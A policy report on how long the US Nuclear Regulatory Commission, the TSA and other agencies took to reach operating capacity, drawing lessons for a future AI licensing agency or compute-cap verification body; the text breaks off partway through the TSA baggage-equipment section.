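# How long new regulatory and verification agencies took to reach operating capacity, and what that implies for an AI regulator

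## What counts as operating capacity, and how to time it

Proposals to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by law mostly take one of two forms. Under AI licensing, a developer may not train or release an advanced system without a regulator's approval. Under a compute cap, governments legally limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Either rule needs an agency with staff, test methods and the authority to refuse. Most of those agencies do not exist yet, so the people drafting the rules have to guess how long one would take to become competent, though the records of earlier regulators and inspectorates can narrow that guess.

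Those records are easy to misread. President Gerald Ford signed the law creating the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, on 11 October 1974. The commission began operations 100 days later, on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*. Five years after that, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the commission's performance "complacent" in its overall assessment, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980). One could defensibly say that the commission took 100 days to start working or that it took more than five years, because each answer times a different event.

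### Four milestones

Operating capacity is what matters for AI policy. It is the ability to carry out an agency's whole legal task at the required volume and quality. No agency reaches it on an identifiable day, but four events with known dates help to estimate when it did. Time is counted from the founding instrument, the law or treaty that creates the agency or gives it a new task. For a law, the count starts on the day of signature.

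| Milestone | What happens | An invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | The agency may use its powers | Month 3 |
| First core act | The agency makes the first licence decision, inspection, screening or enforcement action of the kind it exists to perform | Month 5 |
| Full workload | The agency handles all the cases or sites its mandate covers | Month 30 |
| Independent verdict | An outside audit, inquiry or test first judges whether the agency does its work well | Month 42 |

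The right-hand column describes an imaginary AI licensing agency. It issued its first licence five months after the law passed, but to a small developer who had volunteered, and based on tests the developer ran itself. The makers of the largest systems continued under temporary permits, and the agency didn't replace the last of these with a real decision until month 30. In month 42, the national auditor found that the agency could not reproduce the test results behind a third of its approvals. Timing the agency by its first core act would make it look very quick, even though it still lacked operating capacity after three and a half years.

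The date of the fourth milestone depends on when somebody chose to look. The nuclear commission's founding law required an audit within 60 months of taking effect, so an overall verdict was due at about five years however fast the agency matured. The content of a verdict is therefore more informative than its date, because it shows whether the agency had reached operating capacity by the time of the audit. GAO had already issued 50 narrower reports on the commission, but the 1980 report counts as the verdict because it was the first on the agency's performance as a whole.

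The starting point is harder to set when an agency inherits its staff. The commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had regulated civilian nuclear power under a 1954 law and had run a separate regulatory organisation since 1957. The commission opened in 100 days, but it had some 17 years of practice behind it, so that figure isn't comparable with the time a wholly new agency would need. Any timing of an agency that inherits its staff should state how long the predecessor had existed, so that readers don't mistake a reorganisation for a new agency.

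A treaty body's start-up time should be measured from both signature and entry into force, when enough states have ratified the treaty to make it binding. Ratification often takes years and inspectors have no control over it, so counting only from signature makes them look slower than they were. Counting only from entry into force can make them look faster than they were, because many treaties set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that may spend the whole interval hiring, training and writing procedures. Suppose a treaty enters into force four years after signature, with preparation under way throughout, and the first inspection takes place two months later. The inspectorate took two months counting from entry into force, but fifty counting from signature. A government that wants to know when inspections would begin under a treaty signed next year should plan on something like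 fifty months.

### What a licensing agency would have to do

A licensing agency would have to decide which systems need a licence and what tests they must pass. It would then need access to each system before release, and people who could run the tests or check tests run by others. Finally, it would have to decide whether to grant each licence, and then watch for breaches.

Proposals in the US Congress divide this work differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of the House of Representatives, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. The choice affects start-up time, because the first design needs a private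 testing industry to develop before the regulator can rely on it, while the second needs the government to hire the testers.

Much of what either design needs does not exist yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined what would have to be built for each provision of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. There is no agreed method for evaluating loss of human control over an AI system or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Even tests for help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons lack agreement. Khan expects that developing the methods and a body of certified assessors will take several years. Definitions can also be slow to settle. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, it was still unsettled which incidents a company must report.

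OpenAI's framework would make testing before release mandatory but would not require a license. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already evaluates AI models, would do the testing. It could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement therefore binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", as Khan puts it. Under a true licensing rule, a developer could not release a system without the agency's approval. If the agency was not ready, a queue would form, and the agency would face strong pressure to clear it by approving systems without examining them carefully.

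The workload, at least, looks modest. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, though each may submit several models for review a year. A licensing agency might reach its full workload fairly early but still be years from reaching good verdicts.

### What a compute-cap body would have to do

Developers measure the computing power spent on training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty built on this measure. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted.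 The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, those that name a limit range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Wherever the limit is set, the body enforcing it would have to find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory to their place of use, and check that nobody uses the chips it monitors for a forbidden training run. It would learn of most existing chips through declarations, the formal reports in which states or companies list the sites, materials or activities subject to inspection. It would have to search for the rest.

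Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but ownership doesn't show which building the chips are in. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the total. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities of about 10,000 high-end chips and may miss smaller ones, yet the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any cluster larger than 16 such chips outside a monitored facility. Full workload is therefore hard even to define for a body that enforces a compute cap, because it could inspect every declared site and still not know what share of the world's chips it had covered.

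Researchers disagree about how much of the necessary technology has to be invented before a verification body can start work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals all depend on mechanisms that nobody has yet developed to the necessary standard, such as meters built into the chip and cryptographic proof that a training run kept to the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips already in monitored buildings. They think inspectors, cameras and power measurements can provide much of the verification, and that inspectors can have the hardware switched off where doubt remains. If they are right, the body's start-up time depends mainly on hiring inspectors and gaining access to sites. If the better tools are needed first, perhaps because no government will accept having hardware switched off, it depends on a research programme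 of unknown length.

### Why months matter

A slow start does more harm because the technology keeps improving. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly make models of a given training scale more capable, so a cap set when an agreement is signed will permit stronger systems by the time inspectors can enforce it. Delay also lets chips spread and could reduce the supply-chain concentration that now makes tracking them practical. The search for hidden chips suffers most, because as dangerous systems come to need less computing power, the facilities that inspectors must find get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other two jobs do.

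National legislation has the same difficulty over a shorter period. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a system almost at once, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Given the pace of AI, Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait". The 18 months also cover only the time until the measures take legal effect, not the further months needed to reach a full workload and a favourable verdict.

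Khan also raises a risk specific to federal countries. If Congress overrides state AI laws before the federal regulator can function, neither regime will work in the meantime. California's law is already in force, so the loss would be immediate. The gap would effectively last as long as the new agency takes to start up.

### Earlier studies and the choice of cases

Earlier searches for precedents asked other questions. The most systematic comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored US federal agencies on five variables:

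- intensiveness, from a count of binding words such as "shall" and "must" in each agency's regulations
- expertise, from the share of staff with a doctorate
- enforcement against powerful companies, from fines on members of the S&P 500 share index
- use of risk assessment, from the frequency of related terms in the regulations
- attention to uncertainty, from a similar count

A sixth variable, attention to rare catastrophes, was dropped because it yielded no valid results. The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at the 98th percentile overall but only the 48th for enforcement.

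None of the five variables measures how long an agency took to start. They describe mature agencies, and the nuclear commission's score after almost half a century does not show what it was like in its third year. Anderson-Samways and colleagues present the scores as a way to find cases worth studying and warn against treating them as a definitive ranking. That caution seems right, because the method relies so heavily on counting words.

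The other study, Kelly (2024), is closer to the subject. *Paths to an AI Agency*, a four-week project for a BlueDot Impact course, traces how the United States created four bodies: the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, its cybersecurity agency, and the Space Bureau of the Federal Communications Commission. An appendix covers nine more cases briefly. Large agencies were harder to establish than small ones, and an unclear remit could cause confusion afterwards. Governments usually combined existing units, often in response to an identifiable crisis, and seldom started from nothing. These findings mostly concern the period before the founding law, whereas time to operating capacity is measured from that law. They also suggest that most cases will need the note on predecessors.

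*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) drew lessons for AI from five international security agreements. Its summary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers the agency's purpose, powers, governance and dealings with Iran, but not its early growth.

The timings here come from five bodies, chosen not at random but by judgement about what an AI regulator would resemble. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a hazardous technology and is the only one of the three US cases among those that Anderson-Samways and colleagues scored highest. The Transportation Security Administration had to hire a very large workforce quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis and took on large companies with good lawyers.

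The IAEA is included because so many people have proposed copying it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dates the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023, when its supporters included academics, companies and the UN Secretary-General. Critics soon objected that AI moves faster than institutions can respond, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists among the common objections. The relevant part of the IAEA's work is its safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections it uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The fifth body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, sends inspectors into commercial plants as well as military sites, much as a compute-cap body would have to enter private data centres.

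All five agencies survived their early years. The sample leaves out agencies that a later government abolished in their first few years and treaties whose inspectors never received their full powers, so the five timings are probably shorter than is typical. One treaty left out is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has a preparatory commission with a working network of monitoring stations, but has never entered into force.

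## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission after 1974

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the easiest start of the five agencies. It inherited a working licensing system, and most of the people who ran it, from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its history can show how long an agency that can already process applications may take to regulate well, which for the NRC was more than five years.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

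The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to continue the weapons programme, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), who was the NRC's historian, argues in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* that these jobs were in many respects incompatible. He thinks the agency gradually lost its credibility as a regulator because it gave priority to weapons and promotion.

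One critic compared letting the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Small-scale tests had cast doubt on emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. In 1971 the commission, under pressure to license plants faster, tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

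Distrust was only part of the reason for the new agency. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them sooner. Critics wanted a more independent regulator and the White House wanted a faster one, so both could support splitting the Atomic Energy Commission.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation to the NRC. Weapons work and the development of energy technology went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Department of Energy (2025) describes a book by Wellock and Boyle, the official historians of the NRC and the department, as the first detailed account of how the Act passed.

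### Staff, money and procedures

The NRC's five commissioners took the oath on 23 January 1975, four days after the agency opened. By 30 June it had a staff of 2,006, according to the NRC's *Annual Report 1975*, and by the end of December it had 2,199. Its budget was $148 million for fiscal 1975 and $222 million for fiscal 1976, when its authorised staff was 2,289.

The NRC had a staff of 2,006 within five months because most of its early employees came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). GAO noted that regulation had to continue through the transition and that these employees had rights to their jobs. Four of the first five commissioners also had ties to the AEC. The chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner, and the NRC's executive director for operations had been deputy head of the AEC's regulatory staff.

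Those regulators had been separating from the rest of the Atomic Energy Commission for years before the 1974 Act completed the split. Their organisation became a separate directorate in 1961, its director moved out of the Maryland headquarters to another town in 1963, and it got its own operating budget in 1971.

The NRC also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing procedures. A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and later an operating licence to run it. At each stage the staff reviewed the design and its environmental effects, and an independent committee of experts did its own safety review. Before the NRC issued a construction permit, a three-member board also had to hold a public hearing and make an initial decision, which an appeal board could review.

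Congress also gave the NRC some new duties for which it inherited much less. The NRC had to run a large research programme, license the government's long-term stores for highly radioactive waste, and do more to protect nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. Its waste programme began with one professional and one other employee. Accommodation was also a problem. In 1980 the commissioners still worked in Washington, while the rest of the headquarters staff worked in buildings scattered across three Maryland suburbs.

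### What the NRC could do at once

The NRC was less than two weeks old when hairline cracks turned up in safety-system pipes at several plants. It ordered 23 reactors with similar piping to be inspected within 20 days. The inspections found no more cracks, but cracks appeared again later in the year, both at the first plants and elsewhere. The NRC then required more frequent inspections and stricter leak detection while a study group looked for the cause.

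The agency faced a worse test in March 1975, when a technician at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks near trays of electrical cable and set fire to the insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours. In Walker's account, it nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors affected, even though reactors have backup safety systems to prevent a single failure from disabling everything.

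The NRC investigated the fire and ordered follow-up inspections at every operating power reactor in the country. It could do this in its third month only because it already had its own inspectors. Turning the lessons into policy was harder. A former deputy executive director told GAO that it had been difficult to get the NRC's offices to work together on the issues the fire raised.

Licensing took longer to resume than the transfer of staff would suggest. In the last six months of 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission issued nine operating licences and 14 construction permits for reactors. In the first six months of 1975 the NRC issued none. It issued its first reactor licence, an operating licence for Millstone Unit 2 in Connecticut, on 1 August, and construction permits for two reactors in South Carolina six days later.

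The reorganisation does not seem to have been the main cause of the gap. According to the NRC, new requirements for emergency core cooling, which took effect on 28 December 1974, were the main reason for delays to seven planned reactors. Three more reactors were waiting for operating licences, but their owners had not finished building them. By the end of 1975 the NRC had issued three operating licences and permits to build nine reactors.

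Applicants waited a long time even when nothing went wrong. The NRC had recently taken an average of about 20 months from formally accepting an application to deciding whether limited work could begin at the site, and it proposed to cut this to about 16. This permission let a utility start preparing the site, at its own risk, before the safety review was complete, and it brought construction forward by seven months on average.

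Falling demand also reduced the pressure on the NRC to license reactors quickly. Nixon had wanted the agency in order to speed up licensing, but utilities were becoming less impatient when it opened. Of the about 204 reactors in the licensing process at some point between mid-1974 and the end of 1975, utilities postponed 95 and cancelled 23 during that period.

The NRC inherited an existing caseload on its first day. At the end of 1975 it was responsible for 56 reactors with operating licences and 69 with construction permits, and was reviewing applications for 73 more. It administered about 11,000 licences in total, including those held by hospitals, laboratories, factories and individual reactor operators.

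### What took years

The NRC moved slowly on protection against theft and sabotage, one of the duties that Congress had strengthened. The Atomic Energy Commission had published draft security rules for power plants in November 1974, and the NRC issued the final version 27 months later, in February 1977. It gave utilities until August 1978 to finish the required construction and install the equipment, then extended that deadline because their security plans were deficient.

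Those rules did nothing to improve the quality of guards, which GAO described as the recognised weak point. A rule on guard training and equipment followed in October 1978. In 1977 the NRC also defined the minimum threat that a power plant's security had to withstand, but by January 1980 it had not done so for fuel factories or nuclear material in transit.

The NRC was also slow to make use of information it already had. Utilities sent it several thousand reports a year about unexpected events affecting safety systems, but nobody was responsible for analysing them together. When GAO pointed this out in April 1978, the NRC replied that its review was well coordinated and that any improvement would depend on more staff. GAO raised the matter again in January 1979, two months before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. After the accident, it emerged that other utilities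 had already reported events similar to those that contributed to it.

The commissioners set up an office to analyse operating data in July 1979, and it was working by October, about three months later. The NRC had lacked such an office for more than four years, although the old agency had founded a similar one in 1972. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky told the auditors that the NRC's executive director had abolished that earlier office in 1975 with the support of most of the commissioners. The gap therefore looks much more like the result of a decision about priorities than of the difficulties of starting a new agency.

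The NRC relied on utilities to find and correct their own construction faults, and inspected too little to know whether plants were sound. In late 1976 it investigated allegations of poor workmanship at the North Anna plant in Virginia. Its inspectors found 32 failures to meet construction standards, most of which its routine inspections had missed. The NRC grouped these into 11 violations and fined the company $31,900. GAO calculated that the fine could have been between about $82,000 and about $400,000. The NRC also announced that the findings had no direct significance for safety, though several of its investigators doubted this.

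One remedy was to station resident inspectors at the plants to watch the work directly. In January 1980, five years after it opened, the NRC was still assigning them to selected plants and was only then receiving the extra staff this required.

Emergency planning was also incomplete. In March 1979 only ten of the 43 states with nuclear facilities had emergency plans containing everything the NRC considered necessary. The General Accounting Office wanted the NRC to refuse operating licences in states without adequate plans. In December 1978 the NRC had replied that state and local plans added a margin of protection but were not essential to deciding whether a plant could run.

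New policy was slow to appear. In June 1975 the commissioners asked for a new rule on where reactors could be built. They rejected several staff drafts, gave the job to a special task force in August 1978, and expected its final recommendations around May 1980. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told GAO that the main reason for the delay was a basic disagreement between the commissioners and the staff over the technical approach. The inherited staff could keep the licensing system running, but it also had settled views about how to regulate.

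### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny commission

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the signs and reduced its flow to a trickle. By the time anyone understood what was happening, the reactor was beyond repair. Researchers later found that about half of its core had melted.

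The accident reflected better on the reactor's design than on its regulator. The containment building held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. But the NRC and the industry had both assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe. Walker explains that they had given much less thought to a small fault that operators then made worse. Safety reviews could therefore cover the expected accidents thoroughly and still miss this one.

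President Jimmy Carter appointed an outside inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. The commission reported on 30 October 1979 that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that overall safety had not been its first consideration. One NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still basically set up to nurture a growing industry, although the 1974 Act was intended partly to separate regulation from promotion.

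The inquiry also found that safety problems could go unsolved without anybody deciding to ignore them. When a problem affected several plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license an individual plant without resolving the problem there. This made some administrative sense, because it avoided settling the same question separately for every reactor. But it also removed the strongest incentive to settle the question at all, which was that an applicant was waiting for the answer.

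Operator training failed in a similar way. The company that ran Three Mile Island had trained its control-room staff to the NRC's standards, which the inquiry judged "shallow", according to Time's *Energy: Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. Even full compliance would not have prepared the operators for the accident. The inquiry also called the NRC's emergency response uncertain and ill-defined. The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the most the law allowed.

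The Kemeny commission's report called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, practices and, above all, attitudes. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a later review of eight investigations, supported the criticism of the NRC's attitudes. It found that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but, given its approach to reactor licensing and design, had not considered most of them important.

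### The 1980 audit

GAO's audit of January 1980 is in one respect the stronger evidence, because the auditors had done most of the work before the accident, so hindsight can't account for its main findings. They summed up the NRC's performance as "slow, indecisive, and cautious". The audit covered power plants, waste, protection against theft and sabotage, and research, but left out some areas, such as the control of nuclear exports.

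The auditors did credit the NRC with some improvements. It had encouraged public participation, and it had shut down operating reactors several times because of safety concerns, including five in March 1979 over doubts that they could withstand earthquakes. In fiscal 1979 it almost doubled its resources for regulating waste.

Early in their work, the auditors tried to compare the NRC's achievements with its goals, but found that none of the goals were precise enough to measure progress against. For example, the first objective for reactor licensing in the NRC's five-year plan was to continue issuing licences after thorough reviews and hearings. One former official, whose job had included evaluating the agency's performance, said he had been unable to do so because it lacked measurable goals. The NRC's internal audit office had planned to review all the agency's principal functions by about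 October 1977, but by January 1979 it was three years behind schedule.

### Leadership, inheritance or money

GAO put most of the blame on the commissioners, who had left policy largely to the staff and had never settled who ran the agency. A 1975 amendment made the chairman the agency's principal executive officer, but the original law still gave all five commissioners equal authority, and no chairman had tried to use the new power. It did not help that the first chairman had requested the amendment without consulting the others. Gilinsky recalled that three commissioners learned of it only after the Senate had approved it.

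The second cause GAO gave was inherited habits, though these are hard to separate from the first cause. The Atomic Energy Commission's commissioners had been busy with weapons and research, so they had let appeal boards make the final decisions on licences. The NRC's commissioners kept this arrangement even though regulation was their only job, and nobody seriously questioned it until the agency was almost four years old. GAO conceded that this may have been inevitable, since it could hardly expect former Atomic Energy Commission staff to re-examine policies they had helped to write.

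The five commissioners replied in letters printed with the audit. Four agreed with its general thrust to varying degrees but disagreed about the cause.

Hendrie accepted that the agency had often been slow. He doubted that the first commissioners could have changed much, because the congressional committee that had supervised nuclear regulation for years would have disliked a sudden change. He also thought the NRC was unlikely ever to have enough staff to inspect every plant fully. John Ahearne wanted a single administrator and, until that happened, a clearer law. Gilinsky thought the chairman already had ample authority but lacked a majority among his colleagues.

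Richard Kennedy rejected the general thrust but found many of the criticisms justified. He disputed the claim that the commissioners had given no policy leadership, saying they had spent countless hours directing the staff. In response to the criticism on theft and sabotage, he said Congress had given the NRC the responsibility with "little or no resources" to carry it out.

Peter Bradford thought GAO's auditors were right about what the NRC had done but wrong to call it leaderless. In his view, the agency before the accident had been a machine "designed to license as many plants as would be tolerated". It had pursued that aim resolutely, and the delays GAO complained of were to reforms that might have interrupted licensing. Gilinsky similarly wrote that apparent indecision about waste was partly a reluctance to open questions that might cast doubt on licensing more reactors.

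Bradford's account fits the timing better than GAO's. The NRC dealt promptly with cracked pipes and kept applications moving, but it was slow where a firm answer could have held up a licence. It could also change quickly when it wanted to, as it did with operating data and emergency planning in the months after the accident. A shortage of money explains less, since the budget rose by half between fiscal 1975 and 1976, and research spending went from $98 million in 1976 to about $185 million in 1980. Inspection is the exception, because independently checking the construction of dozens of large plants required many more people.

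If Bradford was right, more time alone would not have fixed the NRC, because the agency changed its goals only in response to an accident.

### The repair

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licences. It began allowing fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980. In August, about 17 months after the accident, it resumed issuing full-power licences. The first went to the second reactor at North Anna, the plant with the 32 construction failures. Over the next nine years, the NRC licensed more than forty other reactors to run at full power.

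The NRC also rewrote many of its requirements. Walker lists new rules on the training, testing and working hours of operators, and a programme of studies on how small faults can lead to serious accidents. The NRC increased the number of resident inspectors to at least two at every site. It also required utilities to produce evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant, reversing the position it had defended to GAO in December 1978.

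The reorganisation was more modest than the Kemeny commission had wanted. On 7 December 1979 Carter declined to ask Congress for a single administrator, because he did not think enough members would support it. The same day he made Ahearne chairman, although Ahearne had told the auditors that he too would prefer a single administrator. Carter's alternative, Reorganization Plan No. 1, took effect in October 1980, almost six years after the founding Act. It made clear who ran the NRC by putting the chairman in charge of the staff, working through the executive director. It also let the chairman act for the whole commission in an emergency, a power that Hendrie had complained the law did not let the commissioners delegate even during an accident.

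### The four milestones

| Milestone | Event | Time from signature, 11 October 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | The NRC opens, 19 January 1975 | 100 days |
| First core act | Order to inspect 23 reactors, about the end of January 1975 | About 3½ months |
| | First reactor licence, 1 August 1975 | 9½ months |
| Full workload | Inherited licences, 19 January 1975 | 100 days |
| | Power-plant security rules, August 1978 at the earliest | At least 46 months |
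| Independent verdict | GAO's audit, 15 January 1980: unsatisfactory | 63 months |

The NRC has two dates for reaching full workload because it inherited one part of its mandate and had to build another. Even the later date is too early, since the NRC extended the August 1978 deadline and still had not finished its waste rules in 1980.

The date of the verdict is also debatable. In December 1976 a congressional committee's review criticised the first commissioners for assuming that everything was in order, but that criticism concerned management. The Kemeny commission reported eleven weeks before GAO and was at least as harsh, but its inquiry grew out of one accident at one plant. Using its date would reduce the figure to about 60 months. On either date, the NRC fell short of operating capacity despite all it had inherited.

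## The US Transportation Security Administration after 2001

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) started with almost none of the NRC's advantages. It had 12 employees when President George W. Bush signed its founding law on 19 November 2001, and 13 in January 2002. By the end of 2002 it employed more than 56,000 airport screeners. No other large agency among the five grew as fast, so TSA is the best test of how much a government can build in a year if it sets a firm deadline and spends whatever is needed to meet it.

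### The law and its deadlines

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines were responsible for screening their passengers, and most hired private security firms to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised the screening. Screeners' pay was low, and their annual turnover averaged 105 per cent.

In the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), Congress moved responsibility for aviation security to TSA, a new agency that was at first part of the Department of Transportation. TSA had three months to take over and a year to put enough federal screeners in every commercial airport. By 31 December 2002, it also had to install enough explosives-detection equipment to screen all checked baggage.

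TSA took over aviation security on 17 February 2002. By July it had absorbed 1,034 former FAA employees, so it had some people who knew how to supervise screening, but it had to recruit the screeners themselves.

### The hiring curve

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General tracked the hiring through the summer of 2002. Its *Aviation Antiterrorism Measures Progress Report* (Stefani, 2002) counted 2,475 screeners in mid-July, about twice as many as a month earlier. Its *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2002) put the number at about 4,000 by the end of July. *Security Sweep*, an article in the magazine Government Executive, reports that the payroll centre entered about 30,000 new screeners in August and September.

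| Date in 2002 | Screeners hired | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| January | None | 13 employees in total |
| Late March | About 300 | First members of a mobile training team |
| Mid-April | 600 | All in the mobile team |
| Mid-June | 1,248 | |
| 13 July | 2,475 | Another 4,000 had accepted offers |
| 31 July | About 4,000 | Another 6,800 had accepted offers |
| 10 September | About 16,000 | On the payroll |
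| End of September | About 34,000 | July's total plus the 30,000 new payroll entries |
| 18 November | More than 44,000 | The day before the passenger deadline |
| 31 December | 56,267 | Passenger and baggage screeners |

TSA took more than eight months to hire its first 4,000 screeners and about two months to hire the next 30,000. *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2002) reports that the agency had planned to hire much more steadily, with 3,700 screeners in May and then more than 5,000 a month until November.

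Two official counts for September disagree. A briefing paper for the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Hearing on Airport Security* (2002) gave nearly 32,000 people hired by 10 September, with only about half on the payroll. James Loy, TSA's acting head, appeared before a Senate committee that month, and Government Executive's *TSA chief* reported the total as 26,300.

Much of the difference probably comes from the word "hired". Stefani counted people only when they reported for training and listed accepted offers separately. The 26,300 seems to include accepted offers, because the same article gives roughly 10,000 for early July. TSA didn't reach that number until the end of July, and then only if one adds the 6,800 people who had accepted offers but not started. Some 5,700 people still separate the two September counts. The figures kept by TSA's contractors, its own offices and the federal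 personnel office never fully matched, as the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) noted. (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed TSA in March 2003.)

The year-end total was close to the 54,600 people TSA had expected to need. Its July estimate of up to 33,000 screeners covered only passenger screening, and it expected to need another 21,600 people for checked baggage. It had already hired some of the baggage staff by November. A spokesman told CBS News, in *Uncle Sam's Screeners*, that some recruits were waiting for the machines they would operate. The estimate had changed most between March and June, when TSA raised its order to the recruitment contractor from 30,000 screeners to 60,000.

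### How TSA hired so many people

TSA's leaders decided at the start to meet the statutory deadline under any circumstances, and working 16-hour days, seven days a week, became normal. Because the agency had hardly any staff, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta borrowed executives from industry. Kip Hawley came from a logistics company to oversee the agency's design, and Cliff Hardt came from FedEx to help build the workforce. Working groups called "Go-Teams" each took on one of the law's requirements and generally reported to one or more of the agency's original 12 employees.

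TSA first had to define the job. In February 2002 it hired the National Skills Standards Board, a small body connected to the Labor Department, which wrote the job descriptions and designed the tests in a month. An industrial psychologist on the project told Government Executive that such work normally takes six months in the public sector.

Contractors did most of the remaining work. NCS Pearson recruited and assessed the applicants, and Lockheed Martin trained them and got them to their checkpoints. Pearson typically made its job offers at an airport on a Friday, and Lockheed started classes the following Tuesday. The mobile team that TSA had trained first then supervised the recruits' on-the-job training. Each recruit had 44 hours in a classroom and about 60 at a checkpoint, compared with the 12 and 40 that the FAA had required. A high-school diploma was enough to apply, whereas people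 who test advanced AI systems need scarce technical skills.

Even so, Pearson had badly underestimated how many people it would have to assess. Its bid assumed about 35,000 applicants for 30,000 jobs, but 1.7 million people applied. Of these, 328,051 completed the assessment and 129,120 qualified. About 61,000 of those who qualified accepted jobs, and most of the rest went into a reserve pool. Recruiting was hardest in big cities. In New York, 61 per cent of applicants failed the first part of the assessment, a computer test of English and aptitude.

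Airports stayed open during this period because the old screening firms kept working. The Act let TSA take over the airlines' contracts, and from February the same private screeners worked for TSA until federal screeners replaced them. This arrangement was expected to cost $1.6 billion. TSA supervised the firms poorly. Stefani's auditors visited two airports and six contractors and saw virtually no on-site monitoring. The firms had more than doubled the overhead rates they charged, and after five months TSA still hadn't negotiated final prices with them.

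The Act also freed TSA from ordinary personnel law. Its head could appoint, pay, discipline and dismiss screeners "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so TSA could recruit as a private company would. When Congress capped the agency at 45,000 full-time employees, TSA avoided the limit by hiring people on five-year "temporary" contracts, according to CBS News.

Most of the delay came before full-scale recruitment began. TSA kept changing its estimate of how many screeners each airport needed, partly because it hadn't finished redesigning the checkpoints. It didn't give Pearson a schedule of airports until 14 June, almost seven months after the law was signed. The company had planned to spend 32 weeks hiring but had to do it in 13.

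### The baggage deadline

More recruiters and longer hours could not help as much with the second deadline, which depended on equipment. TSA needed about 1,100 explosive detection systems, scanners roughly the size of a large car, and about 6,000 smaller trace machines, which detect residues of explosives. That was at least three times as much equipment as all the world's airports then had.

| July 2002 | Explosive detection systems | Trace machines |
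|---|---|---|
| Needed by 31 December | About 1,100 | About 6,000 |
| Ordered | 1,025 | 1,410 |
| In use | 215 | 273 |

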